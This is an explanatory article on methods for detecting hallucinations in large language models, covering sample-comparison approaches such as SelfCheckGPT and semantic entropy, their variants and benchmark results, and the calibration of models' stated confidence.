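# Detecting AI hallucinations by comparing repeated answers, judging a single answer, or checking facts against sources

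## What counts as a hallucination, and what are the three ways to check for one?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next from patterns in a very large body of writing. Its output is nearly always fluent and often true, but it can be just as fluent when it is false. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that isn't supported by the source it should be based on. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that lawyers have taken invented court precedents from ChatGPT, and that hallucinations in fields such as radiology can put lives at risk. The word "hallucination" remains in common use, although critics dislike it because it implies that software has a mind.

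An answer's tone is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found "a surprising number of cases" in which its Opus 5 model, released in 2026, confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. This is why there is interest in automatic detection, which uses a procedure to score how likely an answer is to be wrong. The procedure can compare several answers to the same question, judge one answer by itself, or check the answer against outside sources. Whether each method can catch an error depends on the kind of error and how the model produced it.

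### Wrong about the world, wrong about the document

A model's answer is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with a given text, such as a supplied document or the output of a tool. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of detection methods, uses this distinction to classify hallucinations. Suppose a company's report gives its profit as 3 million and a model's summary gives it as 5 million. The summary is unfaithful, whatever the profit really was. If the report itself is wrong and the summary copies it, the summary is faithful but false, and a checker that compares only those two texts will miss the error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, separately measures "input hallucinations", which are faithfulness failures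 in which the model misstates the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages from the user.

Leading models still get facts wrong noticeably often, at least on hard questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a set of difficult factual questions in many languages, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. About 27% of the answers it did commit to were therefore wrong.

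Smaller figures may not measure how often a model makes factual errors in ordinary use. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for the model's predecessor. The surrounding text suggests that this benchmark counts misleading claims about the model's own abilities, not errors about the world. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the figure dropped to 2% and then returned to 4.2% around the launch, and quoted two Stanford researchers who complained of "barely any details about the evaluation". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does cover factual errors, but in conversations that users had flagged for containing them, and it warns against treating the results as rates for ordinary use.

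The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra's hallucination rate at 51% on its own knowledge test. This figure and the 4.2% can both be true because the 51% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. A model that got 60 questions out of 100 right, got 20 wrong and declined 20 would score 50%.

### Errors that change and errors that stay

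Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that answers the same prompt, "What is the target of Sotorasib?", with KRAS G12C on one run and KRAS G12D on another. The wrong answer differs from the right one by a single letter, and most readers would find the two equally plausible.

Farquhar and colleagues use the term "confabulation" for a hallucination that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. The blog post accompanying their paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, from their Oxford research group OATML, describes a simple test, which is to ask the question again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

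A consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that the model repeats in most or all of its attempts, passes that test. The model may repeat the error because its training text contained a common misconception, or because its reasoning fails in the same way each time. Farquhar and colleagues add a third possibility, that training has rewarded the model for a falsehood. They think it unhelpful to group these cases with confabulation, because the mechanisms differ even though the symptoms are similar.

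In practice the distinction is a matter of degree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The variation looks like confabulation and would rightly make someone suspicious, but taking the most frequent answer as the correction would still give the wrong number.

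### Why the same question gets different answers

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats these steps for each next position until it draws a token that marks the end. A sample is a complete answer generated this way for a fixed prompt.

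Suppose a model has written "KRAS G12" and its probabilities for the next token are 60% for C, 30% for D and 10% for V. Over many runs, about six answers in ten will correctly say G12C. The model computes each later probability from the text so far, so once it has written D, it may go on to describe, just as fluently, how the drug binds to G12D.

Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less even. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling so they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the figures above stay the same. At 0.5, C rises to 78% and D falls to 20%. At 2, C falls to 47% and D rises to 33%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer is C every time. Repeating a question at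 temperature zero therefore tests nothing, because five answers would be identical even if the most likely token were only slightly more probable than the next.

None of this explains why a model gives a wrong letter a 30% probability when it could write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to both training and grading. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to the statistics of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date it has not learned, and it will make errors even if its training text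 contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could push a model in that direction, but the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would cost nine points, and the same guess would lose eight points on average.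 Current models show the trade-off between answering and abstaining. On factual questions without access to sources, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

### One question, three checks

If the model answers "KRAS G12D" in the cancer drug example, there are three ways to check whether that answer is a hallucination.

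Sample comparison means asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If five answers come back as G12D, G12C, G12C, G12D and G12C, the disagreement is a warning that the model may be hallucinating. Methods such as semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT differ mainly in how they turn the disagreement into a number.

A single-response check examines only the answer already given. It can use signals produced along with the answer, such as token probabilities. In the example above, the model gave the letter D a probability of only 30%, which is low for the one token that contains the whole answer. The check can also have a model judge the text, or read the internal state of the model that wrote it.

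A knowledge check compares the answer's claims with a document, a database or search results. In this case, the drug's label names KRAS G12C, so the answer is wrong.

Suppose instead that the training text repeated a misprint many times, and the model answers G12D every time, with a probability of 98%. Five samples agree and the token probability is high, so only comparing the answer with the label reveals the error. Agreement between samples measures the model's certainty, in the narrow sense of how concentrated its probabilities are on one answer, and that answer can be false. Kang and colleagues consider it a significant advantage that certainty-based methods need no internet and no second model for cross-checking. This is convenient, and many questions have no good source at hand. But a method that consults nothing outside the model cannot independently detect that the model learned something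 false. A knowledge check can, but only if somebody finds the right source and that source is correct.

### Who can see what

The choice of check also depends on how much of the model a person can see. Black-box access gives them only the text. Grey-box access adds the token probabilities. White-box access adds the internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while producing each token.

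Customers of a closed commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 always get the text, but they get token probabilities only if the vendor chooses to return them. They cannot see the activations, so no ordinary customer could repeat the white-box analyses of Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's system card. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), such as LLaMA 2 or DeepSeek-V3, can access the text, token probabilities and activations on their own machine.

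Vendors also change how much of a model's output they expose. GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time their paper appeared. In the meantime, they had devised a version of their method that needs only text. Sample comparison and knowledge checks can both work on a black box, unlike checks that read probabilities or activations, and this is a large part of their appeal.

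### Comparing meanings and grading detectors

"It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so a detector that compares texts has to compare their meanings. Detectors usually do this with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a form of KRAS", but the second doesn't entail the first because it doesn't specify which form. When two answers entail each other, a detector can treat them as saying the same thing.

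Small models trained for NLI can do this with little compute, and a general-purpose language model can do it with somewhat more. A knowledge check can use the same tool to test whether the source entails the claim. Mistakes at this step affect the final score. OATML found that its system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, even though the question depends on that distinction.

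To compare detectors, researchers run them on answers that they have already marked right or wrong, and most often report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In plain terms it is the probability that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take six answers with these invented scores:

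| | Risk scores |
|---|---|
| Three wrong answers | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Three right answers | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |

Pairing every wrong answer with every right one makes nine pairs. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three right ones, which gives six pairs in the correct order. The wrong answer at 0.2 outscores only the right answer at 0.1, which adds a seventh. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.) A detector that relies on disagreement gives low scores, like the 0.2 here, to wrong answers that the model repeats consistently.

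AUROC measures only ranking, so doubling every score would leave it at 0.78. It can't be used to choose an alarm threshold or predict how many false alarms to expect. With the threshold at 0.4, this detector catches two of the three wrong answers and also flags one of the three right ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 catches all three wrong answers but flags a second right one.

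## How does disagreement between samples become a score?

A detector has to turn disagreement between answers into a number. This is easier when five answers to the Sotorasib question split three to two than when the answers are whole paragraphs that share some facts and differ on others. Most current methods build on one of two ideas from 2023. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of one answer against other answers to the same prompt. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, scores the question by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning.

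### SelfCheckGPT: scoring each sentence

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) starts by comparing how a model completes a sentence about a famous person and one about an obscure person. The model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", but after "John Smith is a" it spreads the probability over many professions. Repeated answers should therefore agree about Messi and contradict one another about John Smith.

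Manakul and colleagues first generate the answer under test, such as a short biography, at temperature 0. They then send the same prompt N more times at temperature 1 to get N sample biographies. They compare each sentence of the first biography with each sample and average the results to get the sentence's score. A score near 0 means the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means they don't. The procedure doesn't check whether the samples themselves are true.

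Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison. In the NLI variant, a small entailment model called DeBERTa takes one sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. It produces raw scores for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. The method drops the neutral score and turns the other two into a probability:

P(contradiction) = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(e))

Here c is the raw score for contradiction and e the raw score for entailment. The sentence's score is the mean over the N samples:

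score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

Suppose the sentence is "She was born in Leeds" and five samples give contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.7. The score is their average, 0.69. One sample supports Leeds, and the other four seem to put her birth somewhere else.

Dropping the neutral score can make an omission look like a contradiction. If a sample never mentions her birthplace, the neutral score should be by far the highest, but the formula uses only the other two. With c at −1 and e at −2, it gives 0.73, as though the sample mostly contradicted the sentence.

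The prompt variant hands the comparison to a general-purpose language model. The prompt contains one sample and the sentence, and asks "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A "Yes" counts as 0, a "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is again the mean over the samples:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If 13 of 20 samples get a "No" and the rest a "Yes", the sentence scores 0.65. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Manakul and colleagues used in their first trials, replied with a plain yes or no 98% of the time, while weaker models such as the original LLaMA couldn't do the task. The question is whether each sample supports the sentence, so a sample that leaves the fact out counts against the sentence as much as one that contradicts it. A true detail that the model mentions only occasionally will therefore get a high score.

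The other three variants need no entailment judgement:

- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using a standard measure of similarity between texts, and subtracts the average similarity from 1.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them once from the main answer and once from each sample, and scores how often the choices differ.
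- The n-gram variant builds a very simple language model by counting words, or short runs of words, in the samples and the main answer. Its best version scores a sentence by its rarest single word.

The n-gram variant takes almost no compute, and the idea behind it is simple. If "Leeds" appears only once in 20 sampled biographies of the same woman, she probably wasn't born there.

### What the 2023 test found

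Manakul and colleagues had no suitable test set, so they built one by having GPT-3, then the strongest model available to them, write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, nearly all people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 516 sentences (27%) were accurate. Another 631 contained some false information, and 761 were false throughout.

They drew 20 samples for each passage and reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. AUC-PR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100. A detector that guesses at random scores 72.96, the percentage of sentences in the data that are false.

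| Scoring method | All false sentences | Wholly false sentences in partly true passages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 |
| Rarest word | 85.63 | 41.04 |
| Least likely token, from GPT-3's own probabilities | 87.51 | 35.88 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 |

The scores above 90 are less impressive than they look, because nearly three in four sentences were false. The right-hand column shows results from a harder test, which leaves out passages that GPT-3 made up entirely and requires the detector to find only the sentences that are false throughout. The prompt variant still leads clearly, but its score of 53 means that it flags many sentences wrongly, and the NLI variant does no better than BERTScore.

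GPT-3's own token probabilities were the strongest competing method on the easier task. Manakul and colleagues also tried using LLaMA's probabilities for the same text, which doesn't require access to GPT-3's. The best score was 80.92, well below what GPT-3's own probabilities gave. The researchers suggest that models differ in style, so a model can give a common word a low probability if it would have phrased the sentence differently.

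They also averaged the sentence scores over each passage and compared these averages with the human labels. The correlation, on a scale of 100, was 78.32 for the prompt variant and 57.83 for the best token-probability score.

More samples helped, but with diminishing gains. When ChatGPT did the judging, the passage-level correlation rose from 76.47 with four samples to 78.32 with 20. The n-gram variant needed the most samples before its performance levelled off, as expected of a method that counts words. The passages averaged eight sentences, so the prompt variant takes about 160 judgements per passage with 20 samples and 32 with four. Because it needs so many judgements, Manakul and colleagues thought the NLI variant might be the most practical.

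This test is dated. It covers one model, which got most of its sentences at least partly wrong, and almost entirely one kind of text. But it showed that samples alone contain a usable signal, without access to the model's internals or an outside source.

### Semantic entropy: scoring the spread of meanings

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

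H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

It is 0 when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The simplest way to apply this to a language model is to compute the entropy over the exact texts it might produce. This naive entropy increases when the possible answers differ in meaning, but also when they differ only in wording. Farquhar and colleagues asked a LLaMA 2 model which sector of construction covers refineries, mills and manufacturing plants. The model answered that it was the industrial sector every time, but in different words, so naive entropy was high and wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation.

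Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1. They sample each token from the 50 most likely, narrowed to the smallest group that holds 90% of the probability, which excludes very unlikely tokens. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and they mark this answer right or wrong when they test the detector.

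Next, the program clusters the answers. The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster and adds it to that cluster if the two answers entail each other. An answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster. The entailment model has to take the question into account, because "Paris" doesn't state anything until it is read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", where it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

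Comparing each answer with only one member of a cluster saves time, but it assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models make mistakes that break this rule, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

The last step computes the entropy over the clusters. The exact value would need the probability of every answer that the model could possibly give, which nobody can list, so Farquhar and colleagues estimate it from the samples in one of two ways. The count-based estimator needs only the text. It takes the share of samples in each cluster as that meaning's probability:

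P(C) = number of samples in C / total number of samples

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

Suppose ten samples fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the corresponding −p ln p terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten samples shared one meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed, which is the maximum for ten samples.

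The probability-weighted estimator also uses the token probabilities. Multiplying them together would give the probability of the exact text, but longer answers would then get lower values just for being long. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probability per token, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They add up these adjusted values within each cluster and divide by the total over all samples:

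P(C) = sum of adjusted values in C / sum of adjusted values over all samples

The entropy formula stays the same. For example, if three samples have adjusted values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first two mean the same thing, the cluster sums are 1.2 and 0.3. A probability can't exceed 1, so each sum is divided by their total, 1.5. This gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a semantic entropy of 0.50 nats. Counting the samples in each cluster instead would give probabilities of two thirds and one third, and an entropy of 0.64 nats.

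Farquhar and colleagues admit that the length adjustment has "little theoretical justification", although it has worked in practice. They also found that the two estimators perform about equally well, so a customer who sees only a model's text can use the count-based one with little loss in performance.

### How well semantic entropy predicted mistakes

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches, and school mathematics, for a total of 30 combinations of model and question set. Some of the questions come with background passages, which they withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

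Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy. P(True), which uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.687. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The 0.790 figure measures how well the method finds wrong answers of every kind, including errors that the model repeats in every sample, which entropy can't flag. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard it as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. Their argument is reasonable, but 0.790 is still the relevant figure for someone who wants to know only whether an answer is wrong.

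Clustering causes some of the mistakes. When asked what date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the LLaMA 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Whether a missing day and month should count as a disagreement depends on what the person asking wanted to know, which an entailment test can't determine.

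### Longer answers

A biography makes dozens of claims, and no two samples will make exactly the same ones. Clustering whole biographies by two-way entailment would put nearly every sample in its own cluster, so the entropy would be near its maximum whether or not the facts were right.

Farquhar and colleagues found that resampling one sentence at a time, with the preceding text held fixed, also fails because the new sentence often covers a different subject. One sample might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The entropy is then high because the model is uncertain which fact comes next, whether or not it is uncertain about the facts themselves.

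Their solution is to turn each claim back into questions that have short answers:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could have answered, without giving away the specific facts in it.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes the semantic entropy of the four.
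5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

If the claim is "She was born in Leeds" and the new answers to "Where was she born?" are Leeds, Hull and Leeds, then three of the four items agree, counting the claim itself, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. Including the claim also tests whether the new answers agree with it. If the model misreads the question and answers "in a hospital" three times, the new answers agree with one another but not with the claim, so including the claim raises the score.

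The clustering rule has to be looser here. Farquhar and colleagues count two items as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They also assign a question the maximum entropy if more than half of its answers contain refusal phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

The test used 150 claims, 45 of them false, from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than an adapted version of P(True), and also beat simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It was also the best way to choose which claims to discard, as long as no more than a fifth were discarded. Beyond that point, P(True) was slightly better, but with only 45 false claims, small differences like this one don't mean much.

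Most of the procedure's errors came from the questions, which sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim. This is why Farquhar and colleagues ask for two batches of three questions instead of one. Each claim also needs 18 new answers, or 2,700 for the whole test. But every answer addresses the fact in question, while SelfCheckGPT compares a sentence with whole passages, many of which won't mention the fact.

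### Comparing facts instead of sentences

SelfCheckGPT gives each sentence a single score, even if the sentence has a correct birthplace and a wrong year. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) breaks the text into triples, each containing two things and the relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model lists the people, places and other entities in the main answer, then the relations between them, and then the triples in each sentence. It uses the same lists of entities and relations when it extracts triples from the samples. Otherwise one text might yield "member of" and another "belongs to", and the program would count the same fact as two.

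The simplest score for a fact is the share of samples that lack it:

score = 1 − (samples containing the triple / all samples)

A triple that appears in 13 of 20 samples scores 0.35, because 7 of the 20 lack it. Exact matching misses facts that a sample words differently, so Sawczyn and colleagues also tried having a language model judge whether each sample's triples support the fact. In a third version, the model checks the fact against the sample's text, so no triples have to be extracted from the samples. To score a whole sentence, they take the highest score among its facts, which worked better than the average, since one false fact is enough to make a sentence false.

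The gain over SelfCheckGPT is large for single facts. Sawczyn and colleagues extracted 5,488 facts from the GPT-3 biographies and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, label them against Wikipedia. The text version of their method reached an AUC-PR of 93.41, compared with 86.18 for SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant and 65.79 for chance. The comparison favours the new method because SelfCheckGPT scores only whole sentences, so each fact was given the score of its sentence. But anyone using SelfCheckGPT to find which fact is wrong would face the same limitation.

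For whole sentences, the advantage mostly disappears. On the biographies, FactSelfCheck scored 92.45 and SelfCheckGPT 93.60. On FavaMultiSamples, a new set of answers to questions from many fields, FactSelfCheck led by 48.52 to 46.91, with chance at 21.70. The version of FactSelfCheck that compares facts with the text worked best on the biographies, while the one that uses simple counting worked best on FavaMultiSamples, so someone with a new kind of text wouldn't know in advance which to pick.

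Sawczyn and colleagues also tested whether the finer scores help to correct a text. They asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies from its own knowledge. Without any hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspicious sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspicious facts raised it to 31%, though 64% of the sentences were still false. The thresholds used to flag sentences and facts were the ones that worked best on these same biographies, so the gains would probably be smaller on a new text. FactSelfCheck also needs more computation than SelfCheckGPT because of its extra steps.

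### Degrees of similarity instead of clusters

Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that this puts "apple" as far from "granny smith" as from "house". A model that answers sometimes "apple" and sometimes "granny smith" is surely less uncertain than one that answers sometimes "apple" and sometimes "house". Lin and colleagues had already used degrees of similarity in 2023, according to *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025). They treated the samples as points in a network, with a number on each link for how similar the two answers are.

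Nikitin and colleagues put the similarities into a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each answer. They scale the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, then compute its von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics that applies the ordinary entropy formula to the matrix's eigenvalues. Here, the eigenvalues can be read as the weights of the distinct meanings in the set of answers.

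For example, if two answers have similarity s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for two separate clusters. If s is 1, they are 1 and 0, and the entropy is 0, the same as for one cluster. If s is 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33, whereas semantic entropy could only be 0.69 or 0.

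Nikitin and colleagues prove that ordinary semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. If the matrix records only which answers share a cluster, its eigenvalues are the cluster probabilities. The earlier clusters of 6, 3 and 1 would give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy would again be 0.90. In practice, the researchers take the similarities from an entailment model and smooth them over the whole network of answers, so two answers also count as closer if they have neighbours in common.

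They compared methods on 60 combinations of model and question set, and their method outperformed the others in most comparisons. For the largest LLaMA 2 model, its AUROC averaged 0.79 over the five question sets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. For the largest Falcon model, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 for the clustering instead of the smaller DeBERTa, got at least 0.78 from semantic entropy on models of the same families.

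Hard clusters cause more trouble as answers get longer. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 4.1 words, compared with 2.3 for an older Llama model, and that longer answers fall into more clusters. When each of ten samples has its own cluster, their count-based entropy is always 2.30, regardless of their content, so the score doesn't distinguish between such questions.

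Their score does away with clusters:

score = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers i and j, and τ is a scale setting that had little effect. The inner sum is large when answer i has close neighbours among the n answers. The outer sum averages over the answers, and the minus sign means that closer answers give a lower risk score. Count-based semantic entropy is a special case of this formula.

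Across five question sets, the new score raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. For the older Llama model with the short answers, the AUROC rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, which fits the explanation. In the same experiments, the text-only version of Nikitin and colleagues' matrix method scored 0.78 and 0.77 on the two newer models, slightly below plain semantic entropy.

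Nguyen and colleagues settled on ROUGE-L to measure similarity, which counts the words that two answers share in the same order. This choice is surprising after so much work to avoid relying on wording. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" share three of their four words, so ROUGE-L gives them a similarity of 0.75, although only one is right. An entailment test might separate them. Graded similarity reduces false alarms over harmless differences, such as a missing day and month, but it can also understate a small difference that matters.

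*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) guards against this by combining two kinds of similarity. One comes from sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts on related topics close together, and the other comes from an entailment model. The method multiplies the two, so a pair of answers must score high on both to count as similar. Each answer can then belong partly to several groups, say 70% to one and 30% to another. The last step uses Rényi entropy, a family of uncertainty measures with a setting, α, that controls how much weight dominant meanings get relative to rare ones.

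Their results allow several of these methods to be compared on the same samples. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four question sets.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Nikitin and colleagues | Average similarity | Li and Du |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.821 |

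Li and Du's method beats semantic entropy by 0.008 to 0.026. On three of the four models, a much simpler method achieves most of that gain. It measures how similar the answers are to one another on average, without eigenvalues, and its scores, shown in the "average similarity" column, are never more than about 0.006 behind Li and Du's. Li and Du also chose α = 2 after seeing how different values performed on these same question sets. With α close to 1, which is ordinary entropy, their method scored 0.796 on the smallest model, below semantic entropy.

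In a separate test of partial membership, forcing each answer into a single group lowered the AUROC on the smallest model from 0.809 to 0.794. This supports the case against hard clusters, though the improvement is modest. For someone choosing a detector today, one that uses degrees of similarity would be somewhat better, but semantic entropy would do almost as well on short answers.

### How many samples are enough?

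Li and Du's method had an AUROC of 0.729 with three samples, 0.775 with five and 0.809 with ten. With 50 samples it was still 0.809. Ten has become the usual number of samples, and *SENECA* (2026) attributes this partly to the computation needed to generate and compare more.

Ten samples can still miss some of the answers a model might produce. A meaning with a 5% probability has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten draws. The count-based estimator assigns unseen meanings zero probability, so its entropy estimate tends to be too low. This can rank questions in the wrong order, because the shortfall is larger for questions with many rare answers, which are often the ones a detector should flag.

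*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including ones that haven't appeared yet. With ten samples, across five models and four question sets, the corrected entropy was closer to the true value than other count-based estimates. It was also better at picking out wrong answers. The estimated number of meanings alone beat many scores that are more complicated. *SENECA* offers another correction for small samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to reach the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

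These corrections assume that an unsure model gives varied answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that differ little in meaning even when the models are unsure, which leaves the entropy near zero.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) applies the matrix idea to the tokens that a model could have chosen at each step of a single answer, so it needs no extra samples. The score is high when, for example, "699" and "499" are both likely in the middle of a price.

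## What can be learned from one answer alone?

A single-response check doesn't need the extra samples that semantic entropy uses, and it can score the particular answer a user receives. Kang and colleagues distinguish this from scoring the question, which is what semantic entropy does. If eight samples name KRAS G12C and two name G12D, the entropy is 0.50 nats whichever answer the user receives. The probability of the last letter, however, would be about 80% for G12C and 20% for G12D.

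### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest check is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and to distrust answers with low ratings. This works only if wrong answers get lower ratings, and often the ratings hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

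Much larger models can have the same problem. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5, but only 83% were right. Subtracting 16 points from every figure would correct the average, but it wouldn't show which 21 or so answers were wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale and was better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence was closer to the share of answers it got right.

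A model's calibration on one task is weak evidence of its calibration on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. Most models tested a month earlier had been overconfident, by up to 29 points. But when Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol 87 open problems in geometry, it estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and solved 10%. Those estimates were forecasts, which may be harder to get right than confidence in a finished answer.

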